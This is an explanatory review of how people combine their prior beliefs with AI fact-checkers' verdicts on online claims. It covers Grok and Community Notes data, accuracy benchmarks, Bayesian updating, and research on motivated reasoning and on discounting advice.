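# How people combine their own knowledge with an AI fact-checker's verdict on online claims

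## What an AI verdict is and what readers bring to it

An AI fact-checker is a computer system that judges whether a claim is true. Most now run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that answers questions in ordinary prose, often after searching the web. An AI verdict is the system's judgment that a claim is true, false or uncertain, given with or without reasons. Readers have usually read the claim and formed some view of it before they see the verdict, and they may know something about the subject. Researchers draw on psychology and the study of how people use computers to examine what readers believe after seeing the verdict and how much of that belief comes from the AI.

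In 2026 a claim spread online that Keir Starmer, as British prime minister, had banned Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, from the UK. A reader who vaguely remembers Britain turning away other foreign politicians might partly believe it and ask Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked Grok about the claim in a trial of how several chatbots answered questions about current rumours. Grok correctly answered that Starmer had imposed no such ban, but wrongly credited Mamdani with a remark that the UK had "lost its moral compass". When Full Fact asked again after publishing its own article, Grok left out the invented remark but wrongly said that Mamdani was not mayor of New York.

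Readers who take in only the word "false" will form a correct belief from either answer. But someone who knows who runs New York will notice the error in the later answer and might well reject its correct verdict too.

### Forms of verdict

The shortest form of AI verdict is a warning label. *More Than Just Warnings* (Tang, Rohles and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes labels that sit beside a readable post from labels that cover the post until the user clicks. Platforms have mostly used labels to pass on human fact-checkers' findings, but labels can also show an AI verdict. Labels are crude, since a post with conflicting evidence often ends up labelled "false", so Tang and colleagues also tested percentages. An AI verdict shown as a label or score beside a post or headline is called a credibility indicator.

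An AI verdict can come with either of two kinds of percentage, which are easy to confuse. "70% likely to be true" describes the claim, while "False, 70% certain" describes the system's confidence in its own verdict. The second implies a 30% chance that the claim is true only if the system is right 70% of the time when it gives that figure. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested an experimental fact-checking tool that gave the second kind. Participants saw the claim, a true-or-false verdict, the certainty figure, a written explanation and two evidence documents they could open. Some explanations justified the verdict, and others gave reasons for the certainty figure, such as a conflict between the two documents.

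A written explanation gives the reader something to check, but it can be wrong even when the verdict is right, as in the Mamdani case. *GauntletScore* (2026), a report on an automated checker, cites a leaderboard from October 2026 that tested how faithfully models summarise a document they are given. The latest systems from four leading American developers added unsupported claims at rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. A sound explanation can also differ from the one a human checker would give. In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), a comparison of human and AI reasoning about scientific claims, the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 matched the human fact-checkers' in 19.0% of 158 cases. In most of the rest (74.7%), its reasoning was based on the evidence but followed a different line of argument.

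The chatbot answer is the form of verdict that most resembles a conversation. On X, a user replies to a post with "@grok is this true?" and a public answer appears underneath, typically within seconds. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1.67 million English-language checking requests to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, in eight months of 2025. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, examined Grok's answers to requests from January and February 2026. Of the 24,439 posts on which they recovered an answer, Grok's verdict was "true" for 40.0%, "false" for 37.9% and mixed for 20.0%, and Grok declined to judge 2.1%. (An AI model sorted the answers into these categories. It agreed closely with human coders on true and false, but less well on mixed.) Only 30.4% of the answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and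 9.8% offered no evidence.

X also has Community Notes, a programme in which volunteers write short corrections to posts and rate one another's work. AI systems have written notes too since September 2025. In the process described in *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), AI proposes notes and human raters decide which ones X displays. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) explains that raters with diverse perspectives must agree before a note appears. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, put the AI share of notes rated helpful at about 18% in early January 2026. According to a later headline on its *AI Community Notes tracker*, eight bots write half of all notes. Readers therefore see AI verdicts that people have filtered, under rules that bias the selection. As Wack and Warren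 point out, X displays only notes that call a post misleading, so a reader who wrongly doubts a true post gets no help from the notes.

Outside X, people get AI verdicts from chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and from the AI summaries in Google's search results.

### What the reader already has

Prior belief is how likely the reader thought the claim was before seeing the verdict: 50%, say, for the Mamdani ban.

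Prior knowledge is what the reader already believes about the subject, for instance that the Home Secretary decides whether to exclude someone from the UK. It can be wrong. Someone who stopped following New York politics in 2024 may be sure that Eric Adams is still mayor, and will see nothing odd in an answer that says Mamdani is not the mayor.

Common sense is using general experience to judge whether a claim is plausible. A reader who knows nothing about British immigration law or New York may still reason that a ban on the mayor of an ally's largest city would be front-page news.

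Two readers can both arrive at 50%, one after weighing what they know on both sides and the other because they do not recognize the names. If an experiment records only the number, researchers cannot tell these readers apart. Readers also use cues unrelated to the subject. Tang and colleagues describe a 2011 model by Lucassen and Schraagen in which people examine the content itself, look at surface features such as layout and images, or rely on past experience with the source. Examining the content takes effort and some expertise, so in a crowded feed most people use the other two methods. In their experiment, Warren and colleagues treat the reader's own knowledge as one more source of information, alongside the AI's explanation and the evidence.

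When the verdict arrives, it either agrees with the prior belief (a confirming verdict) or disagrees with it (a contradicting verdict). Readers may respond in several ways, and three matter most here:

- They take a confirming verdict as confirmation. They thought so already, and now they feel surer.
- They scrutinise a contradicting verdict, opening the sources or asking again, where they would have let an agreeable one pass. The term for this uneven checking is differential scrutiny.
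- They judge the claim, and the verdict too, by common sense, especially when they know little about the subject.

These tendencies are reasonable in themselves, but readers can take them too far. A second opinion that agrees should usually make a person somewhat surer, and a surprising answer deserves more checking than an expected one.

### Following and rejecting a verdict

Reliance means acting on the AI verdict, either by believing it or by using it to decide whether to share a post. It differs from trust, which Warren and colleagues describe as the willingness or intent to rely. A person can distrust a chatbot and still go along with it because they are short of time.

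Whether it was a good idea to rely on a verdict depends on whether the verdict was right, and the same model can give a wrong verdict and later a right one. After a passenger was nearly sucked out of a window on a Ryanair flight, an AI-generated picture of the cabin window circulated online. Most of the models Full Fact asked at first labelled it real, but all of those models gave the correct verdict after Full Fact published its article.

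| | Reader follows the verdict | Reader rejects the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI right ("the picture is fake") | Correct reliance: the reader disbelieves a fake | Under-reliance: the reader goes on believing a fake |
| AI wrong ("the picture is real") | Over-reliance: the reader believes a fake | Correct rejection: the reader disbelieves a fake |

These definitions are based on outcomes, so a reasonable choice can count as over-reliance. Someone who always follows a system that is right four times in five will over-rely one time in five. Someone who always ignores the system never over-relies but does under-rely. Reliance is also hard to measure. If the reader already thought the picture was fake and the AI agrees, the reader's final belief matches the verdict whether or not the verdict had any influence. Reliance shows up clearly only when the reader and the AI initially disagree, or when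 researchers measure belief both before and after the verdict.

Discernment, the difference between a reader's belief in true claims and in false ones, avoids some of this by covering many claims at once. Suppose a reader gives true headlines an average of 60% and false headlines 40%, a discernment of 20 points. An AI that labels everything false might lower those averages to 45% and 25%. The reader would believe false headlines less, but only because they had become more suspicious of all headlines, and discernment would still be 20 points. Wack and Warren cite survey experiments by Hoes and colleagues, published in 2024, in which fact-checking and media-literacy interventions also made both false and factual information less credible to readers.

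### How accurate AI verdicts are now

Earlier studies commonly put the accuracy of AI fact-checking at 65 to 75%, a range that is now out of date. The range fits a 2023 finding by Hoes, Altay and Bermeo that GPT-3 sorted claims from the American fact-checking site PolitiFact into true and false with nearly 70% accuracy. Some older tools did worse. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, mention one that professional journalists judged to be correct on only 59% of claims.

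The main change since then is web search. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims. They scored the models by macro F1. For each label, such as "false", this measure combines the share of the model's "false" labels that are correct with the share of false claims it catches, then averages the results across all labels. A perfect score is 1. Standard models working from memory scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, while Google's Gemini models did worse with search than without it and rarely cited a page. The low scores are partly due to PolitiFact's six-step scale, on which calling a "Mostly true" claim "True" counts as an error. The best result, 0.90, came when the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. Those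 summaries included PolitiFact's verdict, so that score mostly measures whether a model can pick out an answer it has been given.

*CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) is a better guide to the present. The team turned Community Notes from 2025 into self-contained true or false claims about politics and finance in five languages, and tested models on the most recent 3,578. With web search, Grok-4.3 had a macro F1 score of 83.8 out of 100, Gemini-2.5-Flash 78.1 and GPT-5-nano 75.6. Without search or extra reasoning time, the same models scored 53.9, 68.0 and 38.1. Grok's scores with search ranged from 77.0 on French financial claims to 92.5 on Japanese ones. The answer key matched the team's separate fact-check on only 90.3% of examples, so a flawless checker would probably score nearer 90 than 100.

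Two of those three models are small, cheap versions, and stronger systems have come out since, so the figures may well understate how well the best chatbots can judge a written claim. *SciTrue* (2026) gives some idea of what the best systems can do. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 86.3 on one subtask and 97.7 on another in a test of scientific claims, but the test involved reading tables and figures from papers, which is very different from judging a rumour.

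Real posts are less clear-cut, and even professional fact-checkers disagree about them. For a sample of 100 posts, Renault and colleagues found that the Grok bot's ratings agreed with human fact-checkers' 54.5% of the time and the Perplexity bot's 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. In a newer version of the study, which Wack and Warren cite and which covers 188 posts, the gap was narrower, with 57.9% agreement for Grok-3 and 59.3% among the fact-checkers. These percentages measure agreement, not accuracy. Even a perfect checker would fall well short of 100% against judges who differ this often.

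Fresh news is harder still. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 4,392 claims built around news events of November 2025, giving them only the evidence available by a certain date. The best model scored 72.4% when choosing between real, fake and ambiguous. Human annotators considered 84% of the claims undecidable when given evidence from at least three days before the event. "Uncertain" is often the right verdict on the first day of a story, which is also when many people ask. Full Fact's trial covered this sort of material, much of it pictures and video, and recorded 39 major errors in its first five months. Full Fact does not give the total number of answers, so an error rate cannot be calculated. Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel, and OpenAI objected that the test did not reproduce the ordinary ChatGPT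 experience.

Quality also varies between products. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots before the American midterm elections. In October, 13.9% of their answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT; OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. These were answers to practical questions rather than verdicts on claims, but they show how hard it can be for ordinary readers to catch an error. For Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave voter registration deadlines later than the real ones, and common sense doesn't help readers catch this because the wrong dates look as plausible as the right ones.

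## Theory: how a belief and a verdict should combine, and how bias would differ

A reader who still believes a claim after an AI has labelled it false may be stubborn, or may be responding sensibly to a mediocre checker. To tell which, researchers need a standard for how much the verdict should have changed the reader's belief. They usually use Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that gives how strongly a person should believe a claim after seeing new evidence, based on their earlier belief and the quality of the evidence.

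### One verdict from a checker of known accuracy

Suppose a reader is 80% sure that a claim is true, and a checker that is right 67% of the time, on true and false claims alike, labels it "false". Suppose also that of 1,000 claims the reader is 80% sure about, 800 are true. The checker would wrongly label 264 of the true claims "false" (33% of 800) and correctly label 134 of the false ones "false" (67% of 200). Of the 398 claims with that label, 264 are true, or 66%. The reader should therefore become less sure of the claim but still think it more likely true than not.

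The general rule needs a little notation. P(T) is the probability that the claim is true, P(F) the probability that it is false, and P("false" | T) the probability that the checker answers "false" when the claim is true. Bayes' rule gives:

P(T | "false") = P(T) × P("false" | T) / P("false")

P(F | "false") = P(F) × P("false" | F) / P("false")

Dividing one line by the other removes P("false"), the overall chance of getting that verdict, and leaves:

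P(T | "false") / P(F | "false") = [P(T) / P(F)] × [P("false" | T) / P("false" | F)]

The odds after the verdict equal the odds before it multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which the checker gives this verdict to true claims divided by the rate at which it gives it to false ones. Suppose a reader is 80% sure a claim is true, which is odds of 4 to 1, and a checker that is right 67% of the time calls it false. The likelihood ratio is 0.33/0.67, or about 0.49, so the new odds are 1.97 to 1, which is 66% again. If the checker is right 97% of the time, the ratio is 0.03/0.97, or about 0.03. The odds then fall to 0.12 to 1 and the belief to 11%, so the reader should now think the claim is probably false.

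Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. A "true" verdict from a checker with accuracy *a* adds log(*a*/(1 − *a*)) to the reader's log-odds, and a "false" verdict subtracts it. With natural logarithms, that amount is 0.71 for the 67% checker and 3.48 for the 97% checker. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this scale to add together an AI verdict, a reader's own impression and other users' comments. The sum is correct only if the items are independent. Ten commenters who have all read the same Grok answer do not supply ten further pieces of evidence, and a chatbot's verdict adds less than its accuracy suggests if the chatbot found the same news report as the reader.

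The table adds a second reader, who began at 20%. Log-odds are in brackets.

| | Before the verdict | After "false" from the 67% checker | After "false" from the 97% checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% reader | 80% (+1.39) | 66% (+0.68) | 11% (−2.09) |
| 20% reader | 20% (−1.39) | 11% (−2.09) | 1% (−4.86) |
| Gap between them | 60 points (2.77) | 55 points (2.77) | 10 points (2.77) |

The accurate checker brings the two readers' probabilities close together, but their log-odds stay exactly as far apart as before because the verdict subtracted the same amount from each. If an experiment finds that final beliefs depend less on prior beliefs when the checker is accurate, that does not by itself show that accuracy overcame bias, since the same pattern appears in these two unbiased readers.

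A narrower gap between readers doesn't rule out bias either. Suppose the 80% reader gives contradicting verdicts only 60% of the weight they deserve, while the 20% reader gives the confirming verdict its full weight. They start 60 points apart. After a "false" verdict from the 67% checker, they end at 72% and 11%, which is 61 points apart. With the 97% checker, they end at 33% and 1%, only 32 points apart, although the bias is just as strong. The bias is clear on the log-odds scale, where the gap grows from 2.77 to 3.06 with the 67% checker and to 4.16 with the 97% checker.

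Percentages are also misleading because they make an unbiased reader who already leans one way seem to respond more to contradiction than to confirmation. If the reader is 80% sure that a claim is true and the checker is 67% accurate, a verdict of "true" should raise the reader's belief by 9 points, to 89%, while a verdict of "false" should lower it by 14 points, to 66%.

Real checkers may also be more accurate on false claims than on true ones, or the reverse. Suppose a checker catches 90% of false claims but also labels 40% of true ones "false". Its "false" verdicts are weak evidence (a likelihood ratio of 0.44), while its "true" verdicts are strong evidence (a ratio of 6). A reader who starts out 80% sure that a claim is true should fall only to 64% after a "false" verdict but rise to 96% after a "true" one. A reader who knows that the checker often mislabels true claims may therefore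 be right to give its "false" verdicts little weight.

### When the reader is unsure of the checker

Few readers know how accurate a chatbot is, so a more realistic reader is unsure about both the claim and the checker. Suppose both readers think there is a 50% chance that the checker is 95% accurate and a 50% chance that it is no better than a coin flip. On average, they should expect it to be right 72.5% of the time, so a "false" verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.275/0.725, or 0.38. The reader who started at 80% belief in the claim should fall to about 60%, and the one who started at 20% should fall to about 9%.

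The verdict is also evidence about the checker, which may be a good one that is right 95% of the time or a bad one that answers at random. A reader who thinks the claim is 80% likely to be true expects a good checker to answer "false" only 23% of the time (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95). A bad checker would answer "false" 50% of the time. After a "false" verdict, the reader's trust, the probability that the checker is good, therefore drops from 50% to 0.23/(0.23 + 0.50), or about 32%. A reader who thinks the claim is only 20% likely to be true expects a good checker to answer "false" 77% of the time, so the same verdict raises that reader's trust to about 61%.

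It can be rational to think worse of a checker because it contradicted you. Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation* builds an economic model of the news business on the fact that a Bayesian who is unsure about a source will rate it more highly when its reports match what they already expected. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, also study how a message and its source each affect how people judge the other. The notes to the simulation *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision* give the extreme example of a witness who testifies that the earth is flat. The listener should become very slightly more confident that the earth is flat and trust the witness much less.

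The two readers now disagree about the checker as well as the claim, which will affect how they respond to its next verdict. Suppose both ask about an unrelated rumour that each thinks is 50% likely to be true, and the checker again answers "false". The 80% reader, whose trust has fallen to 32%, should lower that estimate to 36%, while the 20% reader, whose trust has risen to 61%, should lower it to 23%. A researcher who saw only this second exchange would find two people with the same prior belief giving the same verdict different weights, and might suspect prejudice when the difference comes only from their earlier experience with the checker.

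Judging fact-checkers by one's own beliefs works badly when those beliefs are wrong. If a reader is 95% sure that Eric Adams is still mayor of New York and their chatbot correctly answers "false", they should cut their trust in it from 50% to 16%, and will then learn less from its later answers. In the simulation, the strategy fails systematically under some conditions.

Readers can also make a mistake that feels like correct reasoning, which is to use their prior belief twice. The 80% reader might first lower trust in the checker to 32% because the verdict contradicts that belief, and then use the lowered figure to decide how much the same verdict should count. This reader would end at 69% instead of 60%. The 20% reader, who would raise trust because the verdict agrees, would end at 7% instead of 9%. The correct calculation uses the same likelihood ratio, 0.38, for both readers, although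 their trust in the checker afterwards should depend on their prior beliefs.

### Accounts of bias

In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave 48 undergraduates, some for and some against capital punishment, two purported studies, one supporting the claim that the death penalty deters crime and one contradicting it. Students on both sides rated the study that agreed with them as more convincing, and reported that their original views had grown stronger. Lord and colleagues proposed that people take confirming evidence at face value and examine contrary evidence critically, so mixed evidence leaves each side feeling better supported than before.

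Edwards and Smith (1996) set out to model, step by step, how this differential scrutiny works. A reader can scrutinize verdicts unevenly without being dishonest. If they open the sources behind every unwelcome verdict and no welcome ones, they will find errors only in the unwelcome ones. Even if every error is real, the reader's choice of which verdicts to check biases the result.

Peter Ditto and David Lopez found that people check a medical verdict more when it is unwelcome. Decision Science News describes their experiment in *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. Subjects were told they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each put a drop of saliva on a test strip, which never changed colour. Those who believed that an unchanged strip meant illness waited longer before accepting the result than those who believed it meant health.

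That looks like wishful thinking, or motivated reasoning. In *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990), Ziva Kunda describes how the wish to reach a conclusion influences which memories, beliefs and rules of inference a person uses. Kunda adds that people can believe what they want only as far as they can construct a seemingly reasonable justification. A justification for rejecting an AI verdict is easy to find, since most people have heard that chatbots make things up.

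Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, apply the idea to politics. In their theory, people want both to reach the correct answer (accuracy goals) and to defend a conclusion they already hold (partisan goals). A name such as Hillary Clinton's arouses liking or dislike before the reader has consciously recalled anything about the person, and that feeling influences the reasoning that follows. Taber and Lodge predict that readers will rate arguments they agree with as stronger, spend longer arguing against those they disagree with, and choose sources that share their views when they can. They reserve the term "confirmation bias" for the choice of sources, though many others use it for all three. They expect the effects to be largest in people with strong views and plenty of political knowledge, who have both the motive and the means to argue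 back. They tested these predictions in experiments on gun control and affirmative action.

On this account, people are mostly unaware of their bias. They try to be fair and think they have succeeded. So a reader who sincerely says a verdict was unconvincing may still have been biased.

The distortion may also happen before any updating. Manghi, in *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias*, adapts economic models in which people read ambiguous evidence as supporting what they already believe, then update correctly on that misreading. A long chatbot answer with points on both sides leaves more room for this than a numerical score does. For scores, Manghi asks whether the reader considers them worth using. A reader with "non-selective" mistrust ignores every middling score, such as 40% or 60%, while one with "selective" mistrust ignores a middling score only when it challenges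 the answer their politics favours.

### The Bayesian reply

*Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias* (Gerber and Green, 1999) argues that much of the evidence for these accounts fits unbiased updating just as well. In its example, a supervisor has reviewed an employee's work, heard from a dozen co-workers, and concluded that the employee is not doing a good job. Another co-worker then reports that the employee is very capable. The supervisor has no reason to think this co-worker less reliable than the others, but can fairly conclude that the report is probably mistaken. Someone who saw only the supervisor's reaction to this last report might call it closed-minded.

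People who rate contrary evidence as unconvincing may be doing what the supervisor did. However, Gerber and Green add the condition that a Bayesian still moves a little towards evidence they find unconvincing. The 80% reader with the doubtful checker meets this condition, having moved 20 points towards the verdict while still thinking that it is probably wrong and the checker probably useless. A reader who gave the checker some chance of being good but did not move at all would be harder to defend.

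A similar objection applies to the saliva test. Most people who feel well expect to be healthy, so a bad result is surprising as well as unwelcome, and surprise alone justifies waiting longer. To isolate the effect of wishes, researchers need to compare people who have the same expectations but want different outcomes. Kunda came close in a 1987 study, described by Gerber and Green, that compared coffee drinkers and non-drinkers with roughly the same prior opinion about whether coffee harms women's health. Women who drank coffee were less convinced by evidence that it did, which is hard to explain by prior belief. The results of a later experiment of the same kind were less clear. Both groups became more convinced that coffee was harmful after reading a study that found harm, and non-drinkers changed their views more. But non-drinkers also became more convinced of the harm after reading a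 study that disputed it.

Polarisation, in which the same evidence drives two sides further apart, is harder to reconcile with Bayes' rule. Gerber and Green accept that it can occur under the rule when people care about different things or trust different parts of a mixed body of evidence, but they do not think this explains the laboratory results. They question whether those results show polarisation at all. Lord and colleagues asked students how their views had changed, rather than comparing measurements from before and after. Other researchers who measured opinion directly at both points mostly found no polarisation. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, one of these follow-up studies, concluded that it occurs but infrequently. Taber and Lodge attributed the failures to find polarisation to dull arguments and crude single-question scales. When they used sharper arguments and six questions,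 they found it among their more committed and knowledgeable participants.

Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, go further than Gerber and Green and argue that polarisation is itself consistent with an unbiased evaluation of the evidence. This can happen with a single AI verdict. Suppose a reader is 80% confident that a claim is true, but thinks a company has built its chatbot to mislead and puts its accuracy at 40%. If the chatbot's verdict is "false", the reader's confidence in the claim should rise to 86%. That update is correct given what the reader believes about the chatbot, even if that belief is foolish.

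Part of the dispute is about what rationality requires. Taber and Lodge hold that people should collect and weigh new information independently of what they already believe, though they have some sympathy with the view that a carefully formed attitude deserves defending. The example of the doubtful checker suggests that the weight a reader gives a verdict should not depend on whether it is welcome, though the reader's later opinion of the checker may well depend on whether the verdict was expected. Readers can also reasonably favour surprising verdicts when choosing which to investigate, provided they remember that they haven't checked the others.

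In *Learning Together Slowly*, Hill (2017) measured departures from Bayes' rule directly. Hill asked 990 people in the United States how likely they thought various political statements were to be true, such as that median household income fell by more than 4% between 2009 and 2012. A computer then gave them four "true" or "false" signals about each statement, and they updated their answer after each one. Hill set the payments so that honest answers earned the most. Hill also told participants that the signals were right 75% of the time, which made it possible to calculate what each person should have believed under Bayes' rule.

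People updated their beliefs in the right direction, but not far enough. Average belief in the true income statement rose from 57.8% to 73.5%, but three correct signals and one wrong one should have raised it to 92.5%. Overall, participants gave a signal 73% of its proper weight in log-odds. They gave 106% to signals that agreed with their initial belief, which is statistically indistinguishable from perfect updating, and 59% to signals that disagreed. Democrats and Republicans still both moved towards the truth, and party supporters were no more biased than other participants once Hill accounted for their initial beliefs.

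This is good evidence for a real but moderate bias against contradiction. The signals came with a stated accuracy and no explanation, so participants had no reasoning to criticize and no reason to revise their trust, which are the usual grounds for discounting a contradictory signal. The bias may not carry over in full to AI verdicts, where these conditions may not hold.

### Discounting advice

Research on how people take advice describes a simpler, non-political tendency called egocentric discounting. People give their own opinion more weight than an adviser's, even when the adviser is at least as likely to be right. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but can only guess at the adviser's.

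The usual measure is the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moved divided by the distance to the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

If a reader thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true, sees an AI score of 20%, and settles on 62%, the weight of advice is (62 − 80)/(20 − 80), or 0.3. A weight of 0 means the reader ignored the score, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. Averaging the two numbers would put the reader at 50%, a weight of 0.5.

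Whether 0.3 is too low depends on what the AI's score is based on and how reliable the AI is. If the AI had considered everything the reader knew and more, the reader should have moved to 20%. If it had separate evidence that would move an undecided person to 20%, Bayes' rule puts the reader at 50%. If the reader had good reason to think the AI unreliable, even 0.3 might be too high.

The measure also suits numerical estimates, such as the population of a city, better than verdicts on claims. When a reader at 80% sees a score of 80%, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined, yet if the AI's evidence is independent, the reader should rise to 94%. So the measure cannot capture the increase in confidence that should follow when the AI agrees with the reader. The problem is worse when the AI gives only a label. If a researcher counts "false" as advice of 0%, two perfect Bayesians who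 see that label from the 67% checker, one starting at 80% and the other at 20%, will have weights of 0.17 and 0.45. The reader who started at 80% appears to have discounted the verdict because it contradicted their belief, though both readers used it fully.

Lu and colleagues measure the value of an AI verdict by how many of a reader's own impressions it is worth. If a reader's first impressions are right 60% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, one verdict is worth about 3.4 impressions in log-odds. A reader with nothing else to go on should then side with the AI whenever the two disagree. When they fitted their model to people's judgments of news stories, they found that the average user gave the AI less weight than their own impression, although the AI was more accurate. This egocentric discounting is an error of reasoning only if those users had grounds to know that the AI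 was more accurate than they were.

### What an experiment has to measure

An experiment that records belief only after the verdict cannot separate bias from a strong prior belief. *How Topic Novelty Impacts the Effectiveness of News Veracity Interventions* illustrates the problem. In the study, 636 people each read one article, and some were told that an AI system had rated it accurate or inaccurate. The ratings, which were always correct, improved judgments of articles about COVID-19, then a new topic, but had no significant effect for vaccination and climate change. The study attributes this difference to weaker confirmation bias on new topics, but unbiased readers would show the same pattern if they held stronger beliefs about the older topics. After a "false" verdict from the checker that is right 67% of the time, a reader who was 50% sure a claim was true should fall 17 points, while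 one who was 95% sure should fall only 5.

To tell whether a reader weighed a verdict correctly, researchers need to know how accurate the reader thinks the checker is, as well as the reader's belief before and after the verdict. Suppose a reader goes from 80% to 66% sure that a claim is true after a "false" verdict. If they think the checker is right 67% of the time, this is the change Bayes' rule requires. If they think it is right 90% of the time, they should have fallen to 31%, so they gave the verdict about a third of its proper weight. If they think it is right 55% of the time, they should have fallen only to 77%, so they overreacted. Hill makes the general point that unless researchers measure or assume how accurate people think a signal is, they can reconcile any pattern of learning with Bayes' rule.

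Researchers therefore need the reader's belief before the verdict, the belief after it, and the accuracy the reader attributes to the checker. They should ask about accuracy before showing the verdict, because a reader it contradicts may then lower their estimate, either rationally or to excuse not changing their belief. It helps to ask separately how often the checker is right about true claims and how often it is right about false ones. Answers of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, so Hill replaced them with 1% and 99%, a choice that affects how far the most confident readers seem to move.

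With those measurements, researchers can establish that readers give contradicting verdicts too little weight, but not why, because habit, inattention and a wish to be right could each produce the same shortfall. To isolate the effect of that wish, an experiment also needs readers who hold the same prior belief but hope for different answers, as Kunda's coffee drinkers and non-drinkers did.

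## What readers report: confirmation, scrutiny and common sense

The most direct way to find out what people do with an AI's judgment is to ask them. Some researchers ask an open question at the end of an experiment, some give participants a list of possible reasons to tick, and some ask people to think aloud as they work. The answers show things that belief scores don't, such as why a reader ignored an explanation or when they stopped trusting a tool. But the answers are reliable only to the extent that people know their own reasons.

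### Explanations that agree and explanations that conflict

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, ran two online experiments with explanations written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used only PolitiFact claims rated simply "True" or "False". For each claim, GPT-4o wrote two explanations of a few sentences. In the content explanation, it assessed the claim's wording, including emotive language, vagueness and sentence structure. In the social explanation, it assessed the speaker and the setting, such as the person's job, party and record of accuracy. It did not check the claim against outside evidence in either explanation. It wrote the two separately because it tended to make them agree when asked for both at once.

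As governor of New York, Andrew Cuomo correctly said that no city in the state could quarantine itself without state approval. In the content explanation, the absolute word "No" counted against the claim because it might be an oversimplification. The social explanation supported the claim because a governor should know the state's rules and has reason to be accurate at a news conference. For the false claim that athletes were dropping dead on the field after COVID-19 vaccination, both explanations supported a verdict of "false".

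Gong and colleagues did not show participants the model's overall verdict, so that people would weigh the explanations themselves instead of accepting the system's decision. Each explanation still leaned towards true or false, so participants with a conflicting pair received opposing advice. A "false" label above the pair might have settled many of these conflicts.

In Study 1, 213 people judged eight claims about COVID-19. They answered, read whatever explanation their group received, and answered again. Study 2 recruited 231 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and gave some of them COVID-19 claims and others political ones. These participants first answered after reading one explanation, then answered again after reading a second. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

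| | No explanation | Content only | Social only | Two that agree | Two that conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, COVID-19 | 57.7 | 73.1 | 70.6 | 85.1 | 60.6 |
| Study 2, COVID-19, content first | 47.7 | – | – | 73.7 | 31.6 |
| Study 2, COVID-19, social first | 47.7 | – | – | 68.8 | 35.4 |
| Study 2, politics, content first | 56.5 | – | – | 70.2 | 29.3 |
| Study 2, politics, social first | 56.5 | – | – | 77.8 | 22.2 |

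Accuracy was higher throughout when the explanations agreed. Conflicting explanations made no significant difference in Study 1, but in Study 2 people who read them did much worse than people who read no explanation. Participants given conflicting explanations scored 22 to 35%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so they mostly sided with the wrong explanation. Gong and colleagues do not explain this, and they left the no-explanation group out of Study 2's statistical tests. Each claim had one fixed pair of explanations, so the conflicting and agreeing pairs were attached to different claims. The claims with conflicting pairs may have been harder, which could be part of the reason for the low scores.

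Agreement between the explanations was also a poor sign that the model was right. In the pool from which the team drew its claims, GPT-4o's final verdict was correct for 87.2% of the claims with conflicting explanations but only 43.7% of those with agreeing ones. The agreeing explanations used in the experiment must have been right far more often, or participants could hardly have reached 85% by reading them.

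Study 2 ended with an open question about how participants had dealt with the conflicts. Gong and colleagues sorted the answers into four themes.

First, some participants reported becoming more confident in their initial belief. One said that an "initial inclination" to believe a claim grew stronger because the claim gave a clear cause and effect. Another read both explanations and felt sure of their final choice because they had "studied many articles about COVID activities".

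Other participants described thinking critically. One had believed a claim because of personal knowledge, accepted the AI's point that the claim's language was emotionally charged, and still believed it, but with only moderate confidence. Another at first preferred the explanation with the clearer structure, but found gaps in its reasoning while reading on and moved towards the other explanation.

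A third group of answers, mostly from people who were unsure, concerned credibility and evidence. One participant reconsidered after noticing the speaker's position, which made unverified claims seem less likely. Others found the explanations persuasive but complained, fairly, that they contained no concrete evidence.

The last theme is individual differences. Some people gave most weight to the speaker's record. Others gave most weight to the wording, even when the speaker was well respected, and a few could not decide.

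The participant who kept a belief but held it less firmly did roughly what someone applying Bayes' rule would do on meeting weak contrary evidence. People whose answers fall under "reinforcement" may have reasoned just as well from stronger initial beliefs, or they may have ignored evidence that did not suit them. Their comments fit either explanation. Gong and colleagues do not report how many people expressed each theme, so the answers show that both reactions occur but not which is more common.

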